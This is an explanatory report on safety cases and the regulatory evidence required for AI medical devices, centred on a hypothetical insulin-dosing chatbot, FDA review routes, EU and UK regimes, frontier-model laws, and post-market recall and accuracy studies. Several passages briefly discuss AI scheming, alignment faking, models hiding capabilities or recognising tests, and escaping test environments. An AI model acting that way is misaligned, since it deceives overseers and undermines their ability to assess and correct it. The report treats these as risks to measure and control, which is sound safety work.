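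Spot checks can miss many flaws. If 1% of the steps in a long argument are flawed and auditors check 50 at random, they have a 39% chance of finding a flaw. They can do better by choosing the steps that look most doubtful, but that depends on their experience. The rule leaves the manufacturer responsible for the vehicle's safety over its lifetime, even after approval.

### The dispute over frontier models

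Interest in safety cases for frontier models has grown since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published templates. Many of these cases rely on tests of the finished model. For example, if evaluators try hard to get the model's help with a cyberattack and fail, the developer can argue that the model cannot provide it.

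Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think such cases use the name without enough of the method. They object mainly that the argument starts too late. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the product is withdrawn. For the insulin assistant, it would have to explain why the company lets a language model calculate doses at all, when an ordinary program could do it.

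Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One template cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so it would not count an overdose that killed one person. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level.

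Their alternative is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. For each, the argument lists controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the diagram shows what a safety case could look like but could not justify releasing any particular model.

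Any such case also leaves some risk that somebody has to accept. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. They treat what remains as a risk for the developer to accept or reduce further. They admit that multiplying probability by severity, the usual method, doesn't work here, because even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the risk look infinite. They suggest instead the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but developers and regulators would still have to agree on what is practicable.

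Supporters of simpler cases chose the narrower scope deliberately. Clymer and colleagues focus on release decisions, and say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues also discuss steps during development, and treat the notation and the choice of top claim as open problems. They propose a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues reply that separate cases hide how decisions at one stage affect the next, though they acknowledge the rigour of the tests in this literature.

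Whether a safety claim needs evidence about training as well as test results probably depends on the claim. If a model cannot help with a weapon even when experts try hard to make it, how it was trained matters little, provided it is not hiding what it can do. A claim about how a capable model will choose to behave is harder to support with tests alone, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Records of what the developer rewarded in training, and of which warning signs it found and corrected, would then add evidence that tests of the finished model cannot provide.

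According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases altogether because they have bad "epistemic effects", and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence throughout development, and that his criticism applies to paper safety. But a developer that writes its own safety case under pressure to release has a strong incentive to produce paper safety. Examples of developers that delayed or cancelled a release because their safety case failed would be better evidence for using safety cases than their history in other industries.

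## What regulators ask for before approval

In the United States, the insulin company would present its evidence to the regulator, the FDA. In *premarket review*, the agency examines a maker's evidence before the maker may sell the product. How much evidence it asks for depends on the device's risk and whether a similar device is already on sale.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). According to the Congressional Research Service, most AI-enabled devices have been in Class II and have reached the market through a notification called a *510(k)*. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale.

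A new kind of device has no predicate, but its maker can file a *De Novo* request if the risk is low or moderate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a category with its own rules, and later devices can use the new device as their predicate. Class III devices generally need *premarket approval*, for which the maker has to supply clinical evidence.

A 510(k) compares the new device with its predicate and sets no fixed limit on errors. If the predicate led to a dangerous dose in 1 of 2,000 uses, an insulin assistant with the same rate could be substantially equivalent, even though that rate is five times what the company allows.

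An AI device can use an older device without AI as its predicate, but only if both have the same intended use and the AI device doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Insulin calculators are already on sale, but an assistant whose language model chooses the dose would probably need one of the other two routes, because the model could misinterpret a sentence or make up a dose, which an ordinary calculator can't do.

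The company also couldn't avoid review by calling its insulin assistant decision support. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its advice themselves, but this assistant advises patients.

### What a performance study should contain

The FDA describes the evidence it wants in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the agency's lower-priority B-list. Even the final guidance would be a recommendation, and device makers can propose other ways to meet the law.

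The FDA wants makers to use independent test data, which come from different sites than the training data and stay hidden from the developers. It also wants them to explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they will sell. Makers that use synthetic data should explain how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose. This matters a great deal to the insulin company, because all 29,956 of its test conversations are synthetic. Makers can ask the agency to comment on a planned study, and the company should do so before it pays specialists to score that many conversations.

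Before the study begins, the maker should write a protocol and statistical plan that include the criteria for success, the reasons for the sample size, and the treatment of missing data. Afterwards, the maker should account for every participant and justify any repeated test or departure from the plan. For example, if the maker removed two conversations because the simulated users behaved unrealistically, it would have to report this, and reviewers could ask whether the plan had allowed it.

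A good average is not enough to pass. The FDA generally expects makers to compare a confidence limit with a performance goal they set in advance, usually using a two-sided 95% interval. Such an interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, whereas the company's plan left 5% there. With no dangerous doses, the company would therefore need:

n = ln 0.025 / ln(1 − 0.0001) = 36,887 conversations

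The additional 6,931 conversations would take one specialist nearly 600 hours to score. If the test includes several conversations with the same patient, the analysis must also account for the similarity between them.

The FDA asks makers to report results by factors including sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, clinical site and equipment. If they make a specific claim about a subgroup, they need a sample of it large enough to support a statistical conclusion. Otherwise, the FDA asks for a reasonable number of patients from the subgroup. If 5% of the 36,887 conversations were with users who have kidney disease and none contained a dangerous dose, the company could rule out only rates above about 1 in 500 for those users. It could still sell the assistant to them if it made no specific claim about how well it works for them.

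The draft also warns about software that rejects difficult cases. It compares two imaginary phone apps that detect a skin disease with the same model, one of which rejects more photographs as too poor to use. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected as poor quality | 200 | 20 |
| Right answers on the rest | 760 of 800 (95%) | 882 of 980 (90%) |
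| Right answers if every rejected photograph counts as an error | 76% | 88% |

App A looks better only because it rejects more photographs. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis under the worst-case assumption, as in the last row. The same check would apply to an insulin assistant that declines to answer difficult questions.

### Testing the device with its users

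For devices that support a person's decision, the FDA looks at how well the person and the device perform together. In medical imaging, makers usually run a *reader study*, in which doctors interpret the same kind of images with and without the software. A study of the insulin assistant could compare the doses patients inject when using it with the doses they inject when following their usual written plan.

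Makers must also look for *critical tasks*, which could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or skips them. If there are any, the maker runs a *human factors validation*, a test in which typical users carry out those tasks. For the insulin assistant, one critical task would be choosing the right insulin. A patient who uses both long-acting and rapid-acting insulin could read the correct dose but inject it from the wrong pen.

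These tests are good at finding confusing screens but provide little information about rare mistakes. If 15 patients took part and none picked up the wrong pen, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 18%.

### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

The January 2025 draft works best for devices that give one kind of answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. A chatbot can receive almost any question and answer it in many acceptable ways. The FDA considers this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper, which includes 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA, and does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

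Official FDA policy on generative AI-enabled medical devices may be a long way off. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency allowed the first predetermined change control plans, so device makers may again learn from individual decisions what it accepts.

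The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis shows what the software does:

1. It gives information that doesn't point to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs the user towards an action.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

The other axis shows how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin are both high, even though the software only provides information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

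The insulin assistant would therefore rank high even though it only writes text. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank, because the FDA would judge what the advice leads people to do. Advice to patients may also rank higher than the same advice to doctors, since patients are less able to notice a mistake.

Covington notes that the grid doesn't show which products count as medical devices, how its regions correspond to the three device classes, or how much evidence each region would require. The insulin company could find its place on the grid and still not know whether it needed 3,000 or 30,000 test conversations. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to guide how much evidence it expects.

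### Ten elements to benchmark

The paper's proposed evaluation draws on how doctors qualify. They pass examinations and then work under supervision, because nobody can test them on every patient they might meet. The FDA cites two studies that describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs.

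The equivalent of the examination is *benchmarking*, a large set of tests that involves no patients. The paper lists ten elements, and makers would choose those that fit their device's use and risk. The right-hand column applies them to the insulin assistant:

| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does it send a confused, sweating user for help, without sending everyone to hospital? |
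| Staying within its purpose | Does it refuse to calculate a child's dose, even when a parent pleads? |
| Handling uncertainty | Does it hand over to a nurse when the facts don't determine a safe dose? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it allow for the effect of kidney disease on insulin needs? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask about recent injections before it recommends a dose? |
| Calculation and measurement | Does it convert units correctly and question impossible readings? |
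| Communication | Can users with limited reading skills repeat the dose correctly? |
| Robustness | Does it recommend the same dose when the user rephrases the question? |
| Performance in subgroups | Is it equally accurate for users who write in dialect? |
| Acting as an agent (only for devices that do) | Does it ask a person before it changes a prescription? |

The list is useful for finding gaps in a test plan, but passing a benchmark on every element would not show that dangerous doses are rare enough.

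The FDA would test the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and screens, not just the language model inside it, so a model's high score on a medical exam would not be enough. The paper also suggests that suppliers of language models could voluntarily send the agency confidential information about a model, such as its training data and known failures in healthcare. Device makers could then refer to this information in their own submissions if the supplier agreed. The FDA asks what would persuade suppliers to take part, since they have little reason to disclose so much.

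### Who holds the questions and grades the answers

Innolitics likes the idea of shared benchmarks because reviewers could compare scores across products. But the FDA lists contamination and saturation among the problems of public benchmarks, and asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret and run parts of the evaluation. Independent testing would also help small companies that can't afford to build a large test of their own.

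The graders of the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA says this would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", which Innolitics takes to mean that the agency could accept a language model as a grader.

In 2024 Innolitics proposed having engineers and radiologists audit such a grader, with a target of accepting more than 95% of its verdicts. A grader that barely met this target could still raise far too many false alarms to measure a failure rate as low as the insulin company's.

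### Five forms of clinical confirmation

A product can do well on benchmarks and still fail with patients, so the paper adds *clinical confirmation*. It describes five forms, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a *retrospective evaluation*, the device answers questions from past patients.
2. In a *shadow deployment*, it runs alongside normal care, but the people giving that care don't see its answers.
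3. In *standardised patient interactions*, trained actors play patients.
4. In *clinician adjudication*, clinicians judge its answers to real cases.
5. In a *prospective study*, researchers follow patients whose care involves the device, sometimes after assigning them at random to use it or not.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. For the insulin assistant, a shadow deployment would be a sensible early step. A nurse would talk to the patient and choose the dose while the assistant produced its own recommendation that neither of them saw. A dangerous recommendation would harm nobody, and the company would learn what situations real patients are in. But the patient would be answering the nurse's questions, so the company wouldn't learn what happens when the assistant fails to ask one. Actors could help test this, because they can reply to whatever the assistant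 says.

These studies also need a benchmark for the device, such as the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. If a median clinician recommended a dangerous dose in 1 of 2,000 conversations, an assistant that matched this rate would be at five times the company's limit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would get without them, such as a delayed appointment or no help. By that standard, an assistant that exceeds the company's limit might still prevent more harm than it causes.

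The FDA also asks how large such studies should be. If a shadow deployment produced no dangerous doses in 3,000 conversations, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, so the company would still need its large simulated test.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after release. Makers could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance as users or models change.

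Innolitics argues for exchanging studies before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, and that the maker must pay for it before earning anything, which can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the users and versions that matter and can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since it builds such systems and prepares FDA submissions, but its point about unforeseen failures is sound because a pilot can miss rare situations.

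The main objection is that monitoring finds failures only after users have been exposed to them. Suppose the FDA let the insulin company release its assistant after a smaller test, and independent clinicians then reviewed 500 of its 100,000 daily conversations. Each dangerous dose would have a 1 in 200 chance of being in the sample. On average, users would receive 200 dangerous doses before the reviewers saw one, with a 5% chance of about 600 or more. The error rate would affect only how long this took. Users would receive 200 dangerous doses in two days at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and in about a week at 3 in 10,000.

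A gradual release would reduce the harm. If the company allowed only 1,000 conversations a day at first and the clinicians still reviewed 500 of them, they would find the first dangerous dose just as soon, but users would have received only about two dangerous doses by then. The exchange is much easier to defend if the FDA also limits how many people can use a device while its error rate is uncertain.

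The FDA would also need the power to enforce the monitoring. For a 510(k), it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan unless the rules for that type of device do. It can write monitoring into the rules for a new type of device under De Novo, or make it a condition of premarket approval. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the ideas for premarket review fit existing procedures, but those for monitoring may need new legal powers. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs such powers for AI devices. If the agency relaxed its requirements before it had those powers, it would be relying on companies to keep their promises.

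The paper drew more than 500 public comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device makers. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, warned that a badly calibrated regulatory system could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This supports asking for less evidence before release. But the Chamber also wanted patient safety and clinician oversight to be central to the rules, and a patient using an insulin assistant at home at night has no clinician to check the dose.

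### UpDoc, an insulin product that passed review

The FDA has already cleared UpDoc, a product that closely resembles the invented assistant. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, and patients can talk or write to it. The agency received the company's 510(k) on September 29, 2025, and cleared it on December 23 under the number K253281.

Patients need a prescription to use UpDoc. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a healthcare provider enters a treatment plan, which includes the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood sugar targets and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and injections by keypad, chat or voice. UpDoc uses the provider's rules to calculate the next dose from these reports.

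The decision summary divides UpDoc's cloud software into a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", but doesn't describe a language model in either. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, from Innolitics, draws on UpDoc's patent for more detail. In the patent's examples, a language model conducts the conversation and turns what the patient says into structured data, such as a reading of 180. A separate clinical algorithm then determines the dose. If the product works the same way, it uses the fixed-rule design, in which the language model can pass on a wrong number but cannot choose a dose.

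The rules also limit the damage a wrong number can do. By default, UpDoc may change a dose by at most 20% at a time, but the provider can set another limit. If it recorded a reading of 180 as 280, the most it could tell a patient on 20 units to take is 24. The provider also sets how often the dose may rise, usually every 3 to 10 days. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

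The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, names an insulin calculator called d-Nav as the predicate. Both products use a provider's instructions and recent readings to work out the next dose. UpDoc differs mainly in having voice and chat interfaces, using symptoms and being locked. Both products legally belong to a category called "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", even though they calculate insulin doses, not lung function.

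The company submitted three kinds of test:

| Subject | Evidence in the public documents |
|---|---|
| Software | Requirements, risk analysis, and verification and validation across expected situations |
| Cybersecurity | Testing under FDA guidance |
| Usability | Studies in which patients and healthcare providers carried out the critical tasks |
| Effect on patients' health | "No clinical testing was performed" |

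Neither document gives an error rate for the conversations or the number of patients in the usability studies, so a reader can't tell how often UpDoc records "fifteen" as "fifty". The FDA may have seen such figures, because public summaries leave out confidential information. It was also reasonable for the FDA to ask for less evidence than it would for an assistant that chooses its own doses, since engineers can check a fixed calculation exhaustively. They can't check the step from speech to numbers this way, and the public evidence is thinnest for that step.

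The same gap could matter when the product changes. The FDA also cleared a change control plan, which requires the dosing rules to remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan classes new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as user interface improvements. If a language model turns speech into readings, adding a language could also change how often the model gets those readings wrong.

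### Why a congressional brief found no generative device

The Congressional Research Service wrote on June 10, 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. But the FDA had cleared UpDoc almost six months earlier. The dates and wording of the public documents explain the discrepancy.

The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc announced its clearance on June 25, two weeks after the brief. The company itself described the product as the first cleared medical software to use large language models with patients. Before that announcement, a reader of the FDA's decision summary would have found a dose calculator with conversational data entry.

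It seems that the FDA has cleared a product that its maker says contains generative AI, but has not publicly authorised a generative model to decide on treatment. The brief's statement was a fair reading of the public record when it was published. The brief also mentioned a patient-facing product from RecovryAI that received a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026, which gives the maker closer contact with the agency during development and review but doesn't permit sales.

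Following the FDA's draft guidance would have prevented the confusion. It recommends that the public summary state that a device uses AI, explain what the AI does and name the class of model. Makers don't have to follow draft guidance, and UpDoc's summary does none of this for a language model.

### Conformity assessment in Europe

In the European Union, no central agency approves most medical devices. The maker of a riskier device pays a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated, to check the device and the maker's quality system. This process is called *conformity assessment*. If the device passes, the maker declares that the device meets the law and may sell it throughout the EU.

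The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that already need review by a notified body. Makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The notified body checks these requirements along with the ordinary medical device rules. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the insulin company would still have to justify its limit of 1 in 10,000.

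Technical standards are supposed to make such general requirements more precise. A maker that follows a standard the EU has recognised can presume it meets the matching part of the law. Work on these standards has run late. The AI Act's original text applied the high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. In December 2026, an AI medical device therefore had to pass the EU's ordinary device assessment, but not yet the AI Act's additional one.

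### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, started the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out what evidence it should ask for. In this *regulatory sandbox*, companies work with the MHRA on a difficult question about a real product, such as how to detect invented statements or monitor a model after release. The first round included a language model that answers clinicians' questions from national treatment guidelines.

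A company that takes part in such a trial still needs the usual assessment before it can sell its product. The insulin company could use a trial to find out whether the regulator would accept simulated patients. The trials are small, so they are better for showing which tests are practical than for measuring rare failures.

### Frontier models

Most developers of frontier models don't need a regulator's permission to release them. New laws mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the three state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives more detail on the Illinois audits. Reuters (2026) reports on the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers the proposals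 in Congress.

| Measure | Main requirement | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
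| White House accord | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary. Six companies have agreed to do both by December 31 |
| MONITOR Act | Get government approval before releasing an advanced model | A proposal in the US Senate, not law |

Only the MONITOR Act would give frontier models something like the FDA's premarket review. Under the state laws, a developer can release a model without waiting for an official to judge its test results. Publication lets outsiders criticise a weak safety plan, and an audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own plan. But a developer whose plan sets a low standard could follow it, pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

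A regulator that could refuse to approve a frontier model would have to decide what the developer must show. The FDA can begin with an intended use, such as insulin advice for adults with type 2 diabetes, and ask for results from that population. A frontier model has thousands of uses and no single population from which to calculate an error rate. The regulator could instead test for particular dangers, such as whether the model helps people build weapons or breaks out of a test environment. It would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, which the FDA has not yet decided for generative medical devices.

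## How systems that passed review performed on the market

Regulators rely on tests to predict how a device will perform with real patients. Researchers have checked these predictions by looking at which approved devices were later recalled and by measuring their accuracy again in ordinary use.

### Recalls of cleared devices

In a *recall*, a company removes or corrects a product on the market that breaks the FDA's rules. Most recalls are voluntary. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events. Of those events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through a 510(k).

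Part of this concentration comes from the age of the devices. The researchers searched the database in November 2024, when a device cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall. But they also estimated the share of devices with a first recall by a given age, using a method that accounts for short follow-up. About 3.4% had one in the first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that, so the risk seems to be highest at the start.

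The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that evidence from before release does predict trouble afterwards. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled:

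| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The link was much weaker after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups and is 1 if there is no difference, was 1.39 for devices with no information about a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. For a typical imaging product without reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the intervals around these estimates overlapped almost completely.

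### Why the two studies differ

Ren and colleagues adjusted for more than 30 characteristics, including whether a product combines software with hardware. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the combined products and 2.1% of the standalone software. If the combined products also have fewer clinical studies, that could explain much of the raw difference in recalls between products with and without studies, even if studies prevent no recalls. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware.

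However, the larger adjustment may hide a real effect because it included the problems that people had reported with each device. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, comparing only devices with the same problems removes part of the effect of poor testing. The statistical method also pulls weak associations towards 1, and 43 recalled devices are few for an analysis of so many characteristics.

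Lee and colleagues asked whether a device had ever been recalled, while Ren and colleagues modelled the time until a recall and stopped following the devices in August 2024. Ren and colleagues also separated devices whose makers had done no study from those with no information.

Even a device counted as having a clinical study may have little evidence behind it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which first assembled the data on the 903 devices, found that most of the clinical studies were retrospective and that only 2% involved randomised trials. The recall studies therefore can't show whether a large, well-designed study before release would predict later performance better than a small one.

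### Why a recall is a poor measure of error

A recall usually happens only if somebody notices a problem, connects it to the device, and reports it. If the insulin assistant recommends too high a dose and the user's blood sugar falls during the night, the user may blame a small dinner. The assistant could exceed its limit for years without a recall.

Many recalls also have nothing to do with an AI model's errors. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists recalls for low battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Such faults appear because the FDA's list includes a lot of equipment; nearly a quarter of its 1,614 entries are scanners and other imaging systems with AI, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial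 Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A few products can also dominate the totals. Five devices account for more than half of the 113 recalls in the data from Lin and colleagues.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more recalls because more people use their products or because they handle complaints more carefully. The researchers had no figures on how often people used each device, so they could not tell these explanations apart. They also could not count faults that a maker fixed with an ordinary software update.

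The causes given for recalls depend on who classifies them. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices (39%) with reports of use problems, in which people did not use a device as its maker expected, compared with 3.6% of the others. But in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) attribute only 2 of 162 recalls to use error and 68 to software design.

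Both findings could be right. Chen and colleagues counted the root causes given for recalls, which mostly come from the makers' own investigations, while Ren and colleagues counted every kind of problem that anyone reported for a device. If a confusing screen led patients to inject from the wrong insulin pen, the report might describe a use problem, and the maker might later name software design as the cause.

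Reports of individual incidents have similar weaknesses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor, accounted for 63% of them. These products may be poor, popular, or made by companies that report diligently. The database doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from the reports. The database also classified two events as deaths, although the reports gave no indication that the device was responsible. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, which investigators would need to find out whether a device works worse in some hospitals.

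### Few devices have evidence on patients' health

A device can be accurate without helping anyone, for example if doctors already know what it tells them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a patient outcome, such as death, serious complications or quality of life, as their primary endpoint (the main result a trial is designed to measure).

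The title is stronger than the method supports. The researchers found the trials through registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, and could not read all the summaries. They would have missed a trial that began after clearance if the summary didn't mention it. They also didn't count trials that measured patients' health only as a secondary endpoint. But even if they missed nine in ten relevant trials, only about 2% of the devices would have one.

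Lin and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They read the FDA's summaries for 691 devices, and three of the summaries included patient outcomes. Some devices don't need a trial that measures patient outcomes because they only reduce noise in a scan. But an insulin assistant changes treatment directly, so its maker should want to know whether users have fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

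Large studies after release are possible. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany's breast screening programme. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, without calling back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. The study measured cancers found rather than lives saved, and Abulibdeh and colleagues would probably not have counted it.

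### Accuracy before and after release

The most direct check is to measure the same kind of accuracy again, without the maker's involvement. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) did this for prediction tools from Epic, a company whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals. These tools are not among the FDA-cleared devices in the recall studies, but they offer an unusually clear comparison. The figures are AUCs, which measure how well a tool ranks patients by risk, and random ranking would score 0.5.

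| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Independent studies, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Risk of death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, while the sepsis tool performed much worse than reported. The number of test sites does not explain the difference, because Epic's figures for both tools came from three sites. A narrow confidence interval did not ensure similar results at other hospitals either. For the end-of-life tool, the interval around Epic's figure was 0.89 to 0.90, but the three independent studies found 0.71, 0.73 and 0.82. The interval reflects the number of patients in the test and does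 not account for differences between those hospitals and others.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest a reason for the sepsis tool's poor results. The tool used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. A test that counts these cases as successes overstates how well the tool warns doctors of something they don't already know.

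Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, at least as good overall as Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. So a maker's figures can hold up, though these results leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site because the researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

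A good AUC also didn't make the alarms reliable. When the four systems set the tool to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alarm threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many cases or had far more false alarms.

Some apparent drops in performance come from comparing different products. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.77 for commercial products and 0.88 for non-commercial ones. But outside researchers tested all the commercial products on new data, while developers tested some of the non-commercial ones on their own data. The commercial products may have scored lower only because their tests were harder.

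### Separating the causes

Part of the drop from Epic's 0.89 comes from testing its end-of-life tool on different patients. Two of the three independent studies included only cancer patients, and ranking people who are all seriously ill is harder than telling them apart from healthy people. The third study covered people aged 65 or older and found 0.82, which is closer to Epic's figure but still lower.

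*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) tested one AI on breast X-rays from three makers' machines. On images from Siemens and GE machines, the AI alone found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 screenings and radiologists found 4.85. On images from Philips machines, the AI found 4.68, while the published averages imply that radiologists found about 5.8. The radiologists read the same women's images, so differences between the women can't explain the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 95% interval for the AI's figure is 3.09 to 6.81. Setting a separate threshold for each type of machine did not solve the problem.

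Accuracy can also change over time in the same place. Kolla, Linn and colleagues studied an algorithm that predicts which American veterans will be hospitalized or die within 90 days (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025). Between 2016 and 2020, its positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. They found no significant change before the pandemic.

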